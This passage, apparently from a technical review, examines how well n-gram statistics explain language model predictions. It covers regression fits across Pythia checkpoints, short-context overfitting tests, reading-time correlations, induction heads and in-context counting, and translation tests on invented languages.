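The fit then fell sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about 500 million parameters and dropped the most in the largest Pythia models, though never below 0.5 after the first steps of training. Michaelov and colleagues note that these larger models were already doing better than smaller ones on standard tests during this final stage. The three predictors therefore probably miss useful information, not just noise.

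An R² of 0.5 doesn't mean that the predictors explain half of the model's predictions. It is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the model's log-probability for a test word, ŷ is the regression's estimate and ȳ is the average over all the words. R² is therefore high if the estimates are much closer to the model's values than the average is. Log-probabilities vary enormously between words, so separating common words from rare ones can be enough for a high R², even if the individual estimates are rough.

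Suppose the model's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3, in natural logarithms. With an R² of 0.5, the typical error is 3 × √0.5, or about 2.1, so the estimated probability is typically wrong by a factor of about eight, for example 0.05 instead of 0.4. Even with an R² of 0.98, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.5.

Like a correlation, R² is based only on the word that actually came next, so a regression could fit well without identifying the model's top choice. The 98% is therefore not comparable with Nguyen's 78% top-1 agreement.

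The regression has much less freedom than Nguyen's method. It fits four numbers for each checkpoint, whereas Nguyen's method selects one of 610 rules for each token. With those numbers fixed, the fit was almost the same on about 39,000 other words. But the numbers change from one checkpoint to the next, so no single formula describes a model throughout its training.

### Detecting overfitting with short contexts

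A model overfits when it continues to improve on its training text but gets worse on new text. Developers normally detect this by measuring the loss on text held out of training. Nguyen found a possible way to detect it using only the training text.

Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes, enough to make it overfit. With the full context, the loss fell on the training stories but rose on new ones. Nguyen also measured the loss when the model could use only the last few tokens, up to seven. With two to seven tokens, the losses on training and new stories stayed close together, and both eventually rose. Nguyen suggests regularly testing the model on short contexts from the training text and stopping training when the loss on them begins to rise.

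A seven-token fragment such as "had never seen anything like it before" can come from many stories, so memorising one story doesn't help much in predicting the next token. Nguyen suggests that an overfitting model uses its capacity to memorise long contexts rather than to learn the statistics of short ones.

The test might also give false alarms. Pythia's loss on bigram text rose between about step 256 and step 1,000, when the models had processed less than 1% of their training text and could hardly have been overfitting. The bigram text was artificial and Nguyen's fragments come from real stories, but a model may do worse on either because it has learned to rely on the longer context it usually has. Nguyen shows the method on one model and one simple dataset, so it isn't clear how often a rise in loss would coincide with overfitting elsewhere.

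### Checkpoints that resemble n-grams predict reading times better

People usually spend less time on a word if it is easy to predict. For a while, better language models gave better estimates of how long people look at each word. But previous research found that the estimates get worse once a model has trained on more than about 2 billion words.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times depend mainly on short-range statistics, which models match best early in training. Their eye-tracking data came from Provo, in which 470 people read 55 short passages, and GECO, in which 14 people read a novel.

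They correlated each checkpoint's log-probabilities with n-gram log-probabilities and with reading times. They then calculated how closely these two correlations rose and fell together across checkpoints. The table shows the results for first-pass duration, the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they leave it. Gemstone is a set of 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters.

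| Models | Reading data | Unigram | Bigram | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Provo | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Pythia | GECO | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Open GPT-2 | Provo | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Open GPT-2 | GECO | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemstone | Provo | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemstone | GECO | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The figure of 0.99 means that a checkpoint's fit to reading times is highest when its resemblance to bigrams is highest, not that bigrams predict reading times almost perfectly. Anything else that peaks at the same point in training would also score well.

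Counts alone provide more direct support. On Provo, unigram and bigram log-probabilities correlated with reading times more strongly than those of longer n-grams did. Counting n-grams over trillions of tokens instead of tens of billions didn't weaken this relationship, so more data doesn't necessarily make a predictor less like human readers.

At their best, the neural models still correlated with reading times slightly better than the counts did. Michaelov and Levy suggest that neural models may smooth the counts better, or may capture relations in meaning that also affect reading. They argue that the eyes often have to move on before the reader has fully worked out the sentence so far, but they don't claim that people use only n-grams to understand text.

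### Why the stages come in this order

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the main, perhaps decisive, cause of the stages, because they appeared in every architecture, corpus and model size tested. Chang and Bergen had made a similar argument about transformers. Their models had to learn from scratch what each position in the text meant, so the architecture did not favour the neighbouring word.

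But the task of predicting the next word can't produce these stages on its own. A 5-gram model has the same task, yet it computes its probabilities by dividing counts, without first passing through a unigram or bigram stage. The stages require a learner that improves gradually. All of these neural networks learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss.

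A very small model shows how gradient descent can produce this order. Suppose that the score for token t after token c is b(t) + w(c, t). The first number can represent only how common t is, while the second can represent how often it follows c. If the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, the slopes of the average loss are

slope for w(c, t) = P(c) × [p(t | c) − q(t | c)]

slope for b(t) = Σ P(c) × [p(t | c) − q(t | c)]

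where P(c) is the frequency of c, p is the model's prediction, q is the share in the corpus, and the sum runs over every token c. All positions in the text contribute to the slope for b(t), but only those after c contribute to the slope for w(c, t). If "tired" makes up one token in 100,000 and the errors are similar after every token, the slope for b("dog") is 100,000 times as steep as the slope for w("tired", "dog"). The model will therefore learn how common "dog" is long before it learns how often "dog" follows "tired". Many modern optimisers, including the one Nguyen used, adapt the step size for each parameter, which reduces this difference.

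Belrose and colleagues argue more generally by writing the average loss as a sum of terms. The first term depends on single tokens, the second on pairs, the third on triples, and so on. The term for k tokens is divided by k!, which is 2 for pairs, 6 for triples and 120 for groups of five, so the terms for larger groups should matter little at first and become important later, as the network adapts to them. They present this as an intuition, not as a proof that every network must learn in this order.

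Belrose and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers are stronger evidence that the cause isn't specific to language. These networks first relied on simple statistics, such as the average brightness of each pixel, and later on relationships between pixels. They included a network with a simpler optimiser and no warm-up, to check that the pattern didn't depend on those choices. The order therefore seems to come from gradient descent in general, provided the data contain simple statistics that help with the task. But for language models, Belrose and colleagues varied only the warm-up and the random seed, so they didn't test the effect of the optimiser.

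It is also unclear whether a model has to pass through the n-gram stages to acquire more complex abilities. In a conference poster, Michaelov and colleagues point out that scores on standard tests rise mostly after the 5-gram stage, and ask whether that stage is necessary. The same order would appear if complex abilities simply took longer to learn. One could test this by adding fixed bigram log-probabilities to a network's logits from the first training step, so that it starts with bigram predictions instead of having to learn them. If complex abilities then appeared no later than usual, the network would not have needed to learn bigrams first. If they appeared later or not at all, learning bigrams probably helps to build them.

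## Separating short context from sparse counts

N-gram counts can predict worse than a language model because they use too little context or because they have too few examples of the context they use. Given "London is the biggest city in", a trigram model does badly because it uses only the last two words, which don't include "London". Given "the tired dog slept on the", a 6-gram model uses the last five words but can't predict anything, because that sequence never occurs in the four-line corpus. Nguyen's comparison mixes the two problems, since the rules used at most seven tokens while the model could use the whole story. In Izzo's tests, the model received only the string whose continuations he counted, so a shorter context can't explain any of the disagreement.

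### Comparing three predictors

A neural model given exactly the same context tokens as the counts can serve as a third predictor and separate the two problems. If it predicts better than the counts, those tokens contained useful information that the counts had too few examples to use. If the full model predicts better still, the rest of the improvement comes from earlier tokens. The losses in this table are invented to show the method.

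| Tokens of context | Counts | Neural model, same context | Full model | Gap from sparse counts | Gap from short context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

With one token of context, the counts predict almost as well as the neural model, because most tokens appear many times in the corpus. With 12 tokens, the counts predict worse than with four because the exact context seldom appears in the corpus, while the neural model predicts nearly as well as the one with full context. The neural model can use the longer context because it shares evidence between similar contexts. For example, training on "sleepy dog" improves its predictions about a tired dog. Such a comparison should use smoothed counts to keep their loss finite.

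The result depends on how well the restricted neural model uses its few tokens. If it uses them poorly, the method underestimates the gap from sparse counts and overestimates the gap from short context. The easiest way to restrict a model is to cut off the start of its input, as Nguyen did in the test for overfitting. But an isolated fragment can be an unusual input for a model that normally receives more text, so training a model on short contexts is safer.

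The two gaps add up to the total because each predictor has a single loss. Total variation distances don't necessarily add. If the counts are 0.3 from the restricted model and the restricted model is 0.3 from the full one, the counts could be anywhere between 0 and 0.6 from the full model. The method therefore explains why counts predict text less well than a language model does. That is related to, but not the same as, how far their predictions differ.

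### Neural models with a fixed window

In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that, like an n-gram model, uses only the last few words to predict the next one. It looks up a vector for each of those words, joins the vectors end to end and computes the probability of the next word from the result. As *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes, these vectors let the network generalise across similar contexts, which counts can't do.

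Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, enlarged this design to take advantage of modern hardware. The larger model had lower perplexity than a standard transformer when contexts were short, but made poor use of distant words.

Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, compared all three kinds of predictor: n-gram counts with Kneser–Ney smoothing, a restricted LSTM that read only the last few words and started afresh for each prediction, and a full LSTM that read everything from the start of the sentence. The table shows their perplexities on new text.

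| Corpus | Words of context | Counts | Restricted LSTM | Full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 4 | 143 | 106 | 95 |
| Penn Treebank | 8 | 143 | 93 | 95 |
| Penn Treebank | 12 | – | 90 | 95 |
| One Billion Words | 4 | 68 | 68 | 43 |
| One Billion Words | 8 | – | 51 | 43 |
| One Billion Words | 12 | – | 46 | 43 |

The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. On the small Penn Treebank, the smoothed n-gram model, which used four words of context, had a loss 0.41 higher than the full LSTM. The restricted LSTM closed 0.30 of this gap with the same four words, so nearly three quarters of the gap came from sparse counts. On the much larger corpus, which had a billion words of training text, the restricted LSTM did no better than the n-gram model, so the whole gap came from the full LSTM's use of earlier words.

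More context didn't improve predictions from n-gram counts on the Penn Treebank, because longer sequences rarely had a match in the training text. Only 8.6% of the five-word sequences in the test text also occurred there, and only 2.0% of the nine-word sequences. The restricted LSTM kept improving with more context and, with eight words or more, slightly outperformed the full LSTM, which evidently didn't make the best use of its context.

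The choice of network also matters. With 12 words of context, a feed-forward network similar to the 2003 design had a perplexity of 127, compared with 90 for the restricted LSTM. Someone who tested only the feed-forward network would have concluded that most of the counts' disadvantage came from not using words further back, even though a better network could remove that part of the disadvantage with the same 12 words.

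Chelba and colleagues concluded that the memory of LSTM language models extends to about 9 to 13 words. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, estimated about 200 tokens by shuffling, replacing or removing earlier words and measuring how much perplexity rose. Word order mattered in the most recent sentence, but beyond 50 tokens it made no difference, and the LSTM seemed to retain only the general topic.

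The two estimates are compatible if distant words help only a little. When both models could read across sentence boundaries on the Penn Treebank, 12 words of context gave a perplexity of 87 to 91, and unlimited context gave 84. The billion-word corpus can't show a gain from earlier sentences because its sentences are in random order.

### How uncertainty falls with more context

Even a perfect predictor can't do better than the text allows. The lowest possible average loss with n tokens of context is the conditional entropy:

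H(n) = average of −log P(next token | previous n tokens)

where P is the true probability in the kind of text that the corpus samples. H(n) can only fall or stay the same as n grows, because a predictor can always ignore an extra token. The gap between H(4) and H(100), for example, is the information about the next token that lies between 5 and 100 tokens back.

Counts can't measure H(n) beyond very short contexts. Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, which makes their continuations look certain, so entropies calculated from counts are far too low.

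*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) estimates H(n) with neural models instead. A transformer trained on stretches of text predicts the second token of each stretch from one token of context, the third from two, and so on, so a single model gives a loss for every context length. Each loss is H(n) plus the model's KL divergence from the true probabilities, so it can't be lower than H(n), and a better model brings it closer to H(n).

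As Cagnetta and colleagues increased the amount of training text, the losses for short contexts leveled off. On TinyStories, two versions of GPT-2, a Llama-style transformer and Mamba all leveled off at about the same values. This suggests that the values are close to H(n), although the models could share a weakness that keeps their losses above it.

The estimates roughly followed a power law:

H(n) ≈ H(∞) + constant × n^(−γ)

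where H(∞) is the uncertainty that remains however long the context is. The exponent γ was about 0.33 for TinyStories and 0.27 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Doubling the context removes about 20% of the remaining avoidable uncertainty in the stories and 17% in the articles. To halve it, one would need about 8 times as much context in the stories and 14 times as much in the articles. The figure for Wikipedia is less certain because it depends on only three context lengths.

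Cagnetta and colleagues also asked which of the two problems limits a transformer. They divided its loss into the uncertainty at the longest context it has learned to use and the extra loss from using that context imperfectly. To estimate the length of this usable context, they measured how strongly tokens n positions apart are related. This relationship weakens roughly as n^(−β), with β about 0.88 for TinyStories. Noise in the measurement falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training tokens. Tokens n positions back become useful once their relationship to the next token exceeds the noise, so doubling the usable context takes 2^(2β), or about 3.4, times as much training text.

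If the transformer also learns quickly to use the context within its reach, the amount by which its loss exceeds H(∞) should shrink in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power −γ/(2β). The predicted values of γ/(2β), 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, agreed well with the losses of trained transformers. For contexts of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories, the loss from using that context imperfectly did shrink faster than the total. So the transformers in these experiments were limited mainly by how far back they could use the text.

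Counts have the opposite limitation, because they need more examples of the exact context. Suppose four tokens are equally likely at every position. Extending the context from 8 tokens to 16 then multiplies the number of likely contexts by 4^8, or 65,536, and the corpus has to grow by about as much to contain the same number of examples of each. For a transformer on TinyStories, the estimated growth was a factor of 3.4, so Cagnetta and colleagues don't expect their theory to apply to n-gram models.

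The largest models in these experiments could use only a few tens of tokens of context, so the experiments don't show what happens over longer distances. Shannon thought the uncertainty of English levelled off after about 100 letters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that the loss of large language models often keeps falling as context grows to at least 10,000 characters. The power law may not extend that far. According to *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), losses measured over a wide range of context lengths don't follow any known simple formula.

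Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured the gain from each doubling of the context in long documents, using Qwen and Llama models. The gains shrank with distance, following a power law, but continued at every length they measured. If this pattern continued without limit, no n-gram model with a fixed n could fully describe the text, however large its corpus.

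### Tree-grams

In *What's in a Tree?* (November 2026), Das, Cagnetta and colleagues compared tree-grams with many other predictors that had the same limited context. A tree-gram represents each token in its window as a vector and merges neighbouring vectors in pairs by multiplying their matching entries and applying a learned matrix. It keeps merging the results, so with n = 32, the number of vectors falls from 32 to 17, 9, 5, 3 and 2. The tree-gram then works back down through the layers to compute the next token's probabilities.

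Tree-grams learn their vectors and matrices by gradient descent, as transformers do, rather than by counting, and can share evidence between similar contexts. They resemble n-gram models only in having a fixed window.

The main experiments used 529 million tokens of TinyStories, and further tests used 130 million tokens of Wikipedia text and about a billion tokens of educational web pages. The table summarises the results on TinyStories for windows of up to n = 32, or 31 tokens of context.

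| Predictor | Effect of a longer window |
|---|---|
| Longest match mixed with word frequencies | improves up to n = 4, then gets worse and levels off |
| Longest match mixed with a neural model | improves up to about n = 8, then levels off |
| Feed-forward network | improves up to n = 16, but is worse at n = 32 |
| Tree-gram | improves up to n = 32, but more slowly than deep transformers after about n = 8 |
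| Deep transformers and Mamba | improve up to n = 32 |

The comparison includes raw and smoothed counts only up to n = 8, where 60% of the n-grams already occur only once. Tree-grams matched these counts for small n and outperformed them for larger n. The longest match performed well up to n = 4 but then fell behind because exact matches became rare. Nguyen's backoff baseline on Wikipedia similarly gained almost nothing from more than three tokens of context. In both cases, the text contained information about the next token that the counts did not capture.

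Tree-grams stayed close to the estimated entropy up to about n = 8, or seven tokens of context. Beyond that, deep transformers did better with the same window, so a shorter context can't explain the difference. Training could explain part of it, because the reference transformers processed about six times as many tokens. But deep transformers also did better beyond n = 8 in the comparison mentioned earlier, which matched model size and training steps. Larger tree-grams came closer to the transformers, and better training methods might narrow the gap further.

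A three-way comparison with tree-grams as the restricted model would work well up to about seven tokens of context. With longer contexts, it would count some of the tree-grams' own weakness as an effect of missing context.

### How much each problem contributes

How much of the gap comes from short context and how much from sparse counts depends on corpus size and context length. With four words of context, sparse counts caused nearly three quarters of the gap on the Penn Treebank and none of it on the billion-word corpus. With eight words, they caused the whole gap on the Penn Treebank. These figures come from LSTMs reading single sentences. A transformer can use much more distant text, so short context would probably account for a larger share of its advantage over four-word counts.

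The share of the improvement attributed to each change also depends on which change comes first. On the Penn Treebank, replacing four-word counts with an LSTM that reads eight words lowers the perplexity from 143 to 93. If the switch to an LSTM comes first, it accounts for 70% of the reduction in loss, and extending the context accounts for the other 30%. If extending the context comes first, the perplexity stays at 143, and the switch to an LSTM accounts for the entire reduction.

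Sharing evidence thus makes longer contexts useful. On the billion-word corpus, the LSTM did no better than counts with four words of context, but extending its context to 12 words lowered its perplexity from 68 to 46. Giving an n-gram model a longer context would not by itself close the gap with a language model, because the training text would seldom contain enough examples to count.

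## Accounting for patterns inside the prompt

Counts from the training text cannot predict a word that the training text never contained, however large the corpus and however long the context. But a prompt can introduce such a word, and a language model can then use it:

"Mrs Zorbin has a dog. Mrs Zorbin has a sofa. Mrs Quill has a cat. The dog likes Mrs"

The natural continuation is "Zorbin", or perhaps "Quill". Suppose a model gives the invented name "Zorbin" a probability of 0.6. Unsmoothed corpus counts assign it zero probability at every context length, so their total variation distance from the model is at least 0.6. Ordinary surnames cause a milder version of this problem. The corpus contains "Mrs Smith" and "Mrs Jones", but its counts for "likes Mrs" don't indicate which of them this story is about.

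The prompt contains the missing information. An in-context bigram model calculates probabilities by dividing counts as usual, but it counts only within the prompt. It ignores the last "Mrs" because nothing follows it yet. "Zorbin" follows two of the three earlier occurrences and "Quill" follows the other, so the model assigns a probability of 2/3 to "Zorbin" and 1/3 to "Quill".

### How an induction head copies a name

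Transformers can make this prediction with an induction head, a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. As Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, explain, it takes two attention heads in different layers. (A head is one of the separate attention operations within a layer.) If each word is one token, the steps are:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer puts its weight on the token just before and copies that token's identity into the current vector. The vectors for both "Zorbin"s and for "Quill" now also contain the information that "Mrs" came before them.
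2. At the final "Mrs", a head in a later layer compares the current token with these copied identities. The same three positions match.
3. The later head gives each match a weight of 1/3 and adds up the tokens at those positions. The result is 2/3 "Zorbin" and 1/3 "Quill", the same as the in-context bigram model's prediction.

A real tokenizer would split "Zorbin" into pieces, perhaps "Zor" and "bin". Once the model has produced "Zor", the same steps lead to "bin".

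As originally described, induction heads retrieve only the token after the most recent match, which would be "Quill". Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, use the term "statistical induction head" for the version that averages over all matches, and only this version counts how often each token followed a match.

### Corpus bigrams and prompt bigrams in one model

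Bietti and colleagues built a task that requires statistics from both the training data and the prompt. They generated sequences of characters from the bigram frequencies of Shakespeare's text, except after a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, but that character varied between sequences. The model could learn the ordinary bigrams during training, but it had to find the triggers' continuations in the prompt.

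After a continuation had appeared once, a two-layer transformer predicted it with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. It can find an earlier "Mrs", but the vector there doesn't contain the next word. It also can't find the next word by searching for "Mrs", because no earlier layer has copied "Mrs" into that word's vector.

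A simplified version of the network learned the ordinary bigrams sooner than the induction head. The induction head took longer because its parts depend on each other. The network could learn where to direct its attention only after it had learned to turn copied characters into predictions, which is possible even while attention is spread evenly over the sequence.

When the triggers varied, the induction head was active for every repeated character, so the model also had to choose between the two sources. It often followed the induction head, but it tended to follow the ordinary bigrams when the copied character was already among their most likely continuations. This makes sense because an earlier "th" is weak evidence that "t" is a trigger, whereas an earlier "tq" is strong evidence.

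*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) points out that corpus bigrams stored as log-probabilities can only lower a token's score, because log-probabilities are never positive. Suppose the bigram probability after "Mrs" is 0.01 for "Smith" and one in a billion for "Zorbin". Their scores are −4.6 and −20.7. Even if the induction head correctly identifies "Zorbin" from the prompt, it has to add more than 16 to that name's score to put it ahead.

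### Learning to count in random Markov chains

Edelman and colleagues removed the corpus statistics altogether. They generated each training sequence from a new, random Markov chain, usually with two or three symbols. Nothing the network learned about one chain's probabilities helped with the next, so it had to estimate them from the sequence. The best estimate is essentially a smoothed in-context bigram:

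P(j after i) = (c + 1) / (N + k)

where c is how often j has followed i in the sequence, N is how often any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. If the ten different words in the Zorbin prompt were the whole vocabulary, "Zorbin" would get 3/13, "Quill" 2/13 and each of the other eight words 1/13. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "Zorbin" would get only 3/50,003. Adding 1 to every count is right for random chains, in which any symbol may well follow any other, but far too much for language.

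Two-layer transformers learned to make nearly optimal predictions in stages. They began with uniform predictions, then used the frequency of each symbol in the sequence, and after a long plateau switched rapidly to in-context bigrams. By the end of training, their attention followed the two steps described above. One-layer transformers never switched to bigrams. On chains where each symbol depended on the previous two, transformers with three heads per layer went on to use trigrams, while those with a single head did no better than bigrams.

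The order resembles that of language models in training, but these statistics come from the sequence, not from a corpus. Edelman and colleagues also trained some transformers on chains where symbol frequencies didn't help with prediction. These models learned the bigram solution much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. In this task, the simpler solution seems to delay the better one rather than help the network reach it. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) offers an explanation for such plateaus. Its authors constructed parameter settings that compute shorter in-context n-grams and found that the loss is nearly flat around them, so the gradient provides little information about how to improve the parameters.

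These results come from very favourable conditions. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited training data and didn't examine how well the model performs on chains from a different distribution than the one it was trained on.

### Longer matches

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, used sequences somewhat more like language. They generated random automata, machines that move between a few states and produce a symbol with each move. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the test automata were new to the model.

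In an eight-layer transformer, two early heads each attended to the preceding token, and together they made the previous two tokens available at each position. A head in the fifth layer then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. When the prompt ended in "nh", for example, it attended to the symbols after every previous "nh". It did not seem to single out symbols that the automaton had produced from the same state, which it might have done if the model were working out the automaton itself.

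The predictions support the same conclusion. The table gives the average total variation distance between a 12-layer transformer and other predictors over the first 100 symbols of each test sequence.

| Predictor | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|
| Small network that combines in-context frequencies for n = 1 to 3 | 0.16 |
| In-context trigram counts with backoff | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch algorithm, which tries to reconstruct the automaton | 0.31 |
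| True probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were closer to the trigram counts than to the true probabilities, so the counts must share some of the transformer's errors. Learning the task well therefore can't fully explain the match. The small network also learned to predict the next symbol, not to imitate the transformer, and unlike in Nguyen's method, nobody chose a different rule in hindsight for each prediction.

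Akyürek and colleagues also tested in-context counting on ordinary text. They added attention heads with a fixed n-gram matching pattern to models with 340 million parameters. This lowered perplexity on SlimPajama, a large text corpus, by up to 6.7%. Repetition within a document therefore helps predict real text, and these models had not made full use of it without the added heads.

### Partial matches

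Long matches are even rarer in a prompt than in a corpus, so strict counting soon runs out of examples. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that an induction head can handle this much as classic n-gram models did. It can give some weight to every earlier position, depending on how many of the preceding tokens match the current context:

weight = exp(β × number of matching tokens)

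With β = 2.3, each matching token multiplies the weight by about 10. Suppose a longer prompt ends in "likes Mrs". That pair has occurred once before, followed by "Quill". "Mrs" has also occurred five times after other words, always followed by "Zorbin". A strict in-context trigram gives "Quill" a probability of 1. The induction head gives "Quill" a weight of 10 × 10 = 100 and "Zorbin" a weight of 5 × 10 = 50. Ignoring positions where neither token matches, their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

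As β grows, this approaches strict counting. If the full context has never occurred, the head relies on partial matches, so it backs off without a separate rule. It can also use positions where only the earlier token matches, as Nguyen's wildcard patterns do. A marker at the start of the sequence can provide another kind of smoothing by adding the same small amount to every token's count when the head puts some weight on it.

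D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on chains drawn from five symbols, where each symbol depended on the previous two. In one version of the task, contexts with the same last symbol tended to have similar continuations. The transformers spread their attention over full and partial matches to the current context, and they predicted better than counts of full matches alone with any of the fixed constants tested. A hand-built network with two adjustable numbers, one for each position in the context, performed about as well.

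### Pythia on bigram text

The evidence from real language models is less direct. Later in training, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia's loss fell as it read further into text generated from the Pile's n-gram statistics. On the bigram text, this decline appeared only after step 8,000, about 6% of the way through training. On the unigram text, some decline appeared by step 1,000 and more after step 8,000. Belrose and colleagues compared only six checkpoints, and they describe the link between this change and the model's overall loss as correlational.

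Counting within the sequence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most of the different tokens in a 2,049-token sequence occur too few times for the model to estimate what follows them. The sequence's bigram statistics are also those of the training corpus, so the model could have inferred from the nonsensical text that only the previous token matters, and then used bigram statistics it learned during training. This shortcut was impossible with Edelman and colleagues' random chains. One could rule it out for Pythia too by generating text from a bigram model with scrambled statistics.

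### Sequences with hidden states

Hidden Markov models provide a harder test of in-context counting. In a simple example, someone rolls one of two loaded dice and occasionally swaps them, and an observer sees only the rolls. If each die nearly always shows its own number, the last roll is enough to predict the next. If the dice differ only slightly and the swaps are rare, the observer needs many rolls to work out which die is in use.

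Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave sequences from 75 such processes to 12 language models with up to 8 billion parameters and no special training for the task. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer, but no single standard algorithm matched the models' predictions in every setting.

Dai and colleagues then trained linear probes on one of the models, Qwen-3-1.7B. These probes are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the model's internal vectors. The probes could decode the predictions of an in-context bigram model, both when the last symbol was enough and when Qwen had to track the hidden state.

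To test whether the model used this information, they ran the model on one sequence and replaced some or all of its internal vector with information from another sequence. If the model relies on the replaced information, its prediction should move towards the one the second sequence implies. They first replaced the whole vector, then only its main directions, and finally made the smallest change needed to alter the probe's reading.

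Changing the bigram information shifted the predictions when the last symbol was enough to predict the next one, but had almost no effect when the hidden state mattered. A "soft n-gram" worked in both cases. In this test, it added up contributions from each of the last four symbols, with weights fitted to the sequence so far. Unlike a table of counts, it doesn't need the same four symbols to have appeared together before.

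Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the best prediction from a limited window of recent symbols and do not perform optimal inference. But changing the optimal estimate of the hidden state also steered Qwen's predictions in both settings. The two quantities are likely correlated, so the experiment is better evidence against simple bigrams than for any particular alternative.

The interventions also show that decoding a quantity from a model does not establish that the model uses it. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could recover the optimal estimate, but even replacing the whole vector did not produce the expected change. The same doubt applies to the n-gram frequencies that Akyürek and colleagues decoded from their transformers. Dai and colleagues used only artificial sequences with at most eight symbols, so their results may not carry over to ordinary text.

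### Is this still an n-gram account?

One way to account for these patterns using only n-gram counts is to take a weighted average of the predictions from the prompt counts and the corpus counts. With a weight of 0.6 on the prompt, "Zorbin" gets a probability of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 instead of zero.

But the prompt counts don't depend on the training data. The model learned a procedure for using them from its training text, and that procedure works even for a name the text never contained. No corpus n-gram can represent this procedure. Nguyen's patterns come closer because a wildcard matches any token, but they can't require two wildcards to match the same token. In-context counting is a counterexample to the claim that statistics of the training text explain the model's predictions. It supports only the broader claim that the model makes some predictions by counting.

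The average also needs a suitable weight for each token, one that favors the prompt after "Mrs" and probably the corpus after "because". As with Nguyen's fitted rules, much of the accuracy may depend on this choice, which the counts don't determine.

Some predictions rely on the prompt but don't come from repetition. Akyürek and colleagues mention that a few pairs of English and Spanish sentences can lead a model to translate a new one. The examples show the task but needn't contain the Spanish words in the answer. In another case, after "Zorbin is a dog. When a stranger comes to the door, Zorbin", a likely continuation is "barks". The in-context bigram predicts "is", the only word that has followed "Zorbin", and the corpus has no counts for the name. To predict "barks", the model has to combine a fact from the prompt with what it learned about dogs in training.

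## Testing predictions with no supporting match in the corpus

A language model and an n-gram model can agree because both predict ordinary text well. A sharper test uses tasks for which the corpus contains no relevant match, or for which the usual continuation of the matching text is wrong. Predictions from corpus counts should fail on these tasks, so a language model that succeeds must be using something else. If the language model makes the same mistake as the n-gram model, that is better evidence for an n-gram account than a shared correct answer would be. Researchers have found both results.

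### Translating between invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that language models rely only on surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They gave models English descriptions of invented languages and asked them to write in those languages. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without its thinking mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Each produced 50 outputs per task.

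One task involves two languages, A and B. The prompt contains two sentences in A, "Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw. Marypq-gvijw qtoqw", and explains that Mary spoke to her mother and her mother smiled. The model has to translate them into B, which has the same verb roots but different rules:

- The verb comes last in A, but between subject and object in B.
- The ending "-qw" marks the past in A but the future in B, where the past is "-jx".
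- B describes family relationships in terms of time. "Px" means "she" and "mqi" means "before", so Mary's mother is "px-mqi-Mary".

The correct answer is "Mary gjyqazk-jx px-mqi-Mary. Px-mqi-Mary qto-jx." Counts from the prompt give the wrong ending, because the only ending that follows "gjyqazk" there is "-qw". A model that copied it would write that Mary will speak to her mother. Counting the endings that appear next to the word "past" doesn't help either, since the prompt pairs it once with "-qw", for A, and once with "-jx", for B.

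In a harder task, the model translates "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad" into digits and punctuation. The first sentence works like this:

| English | Code | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| her | 354 | 3 pronoun, 5 female, 4 possession |
| mother's | 756 | 7 parent, 5 female, 6 possession |
| cat | 8 | 8 cat |
| was happy | 95! | 9 "to be", 5 past, ! positive emotion |

A zero separates the words, so the sentence becomes "354075608095!", followed by a hyphen. The prompt spells out the digits, so the model can't copy them.

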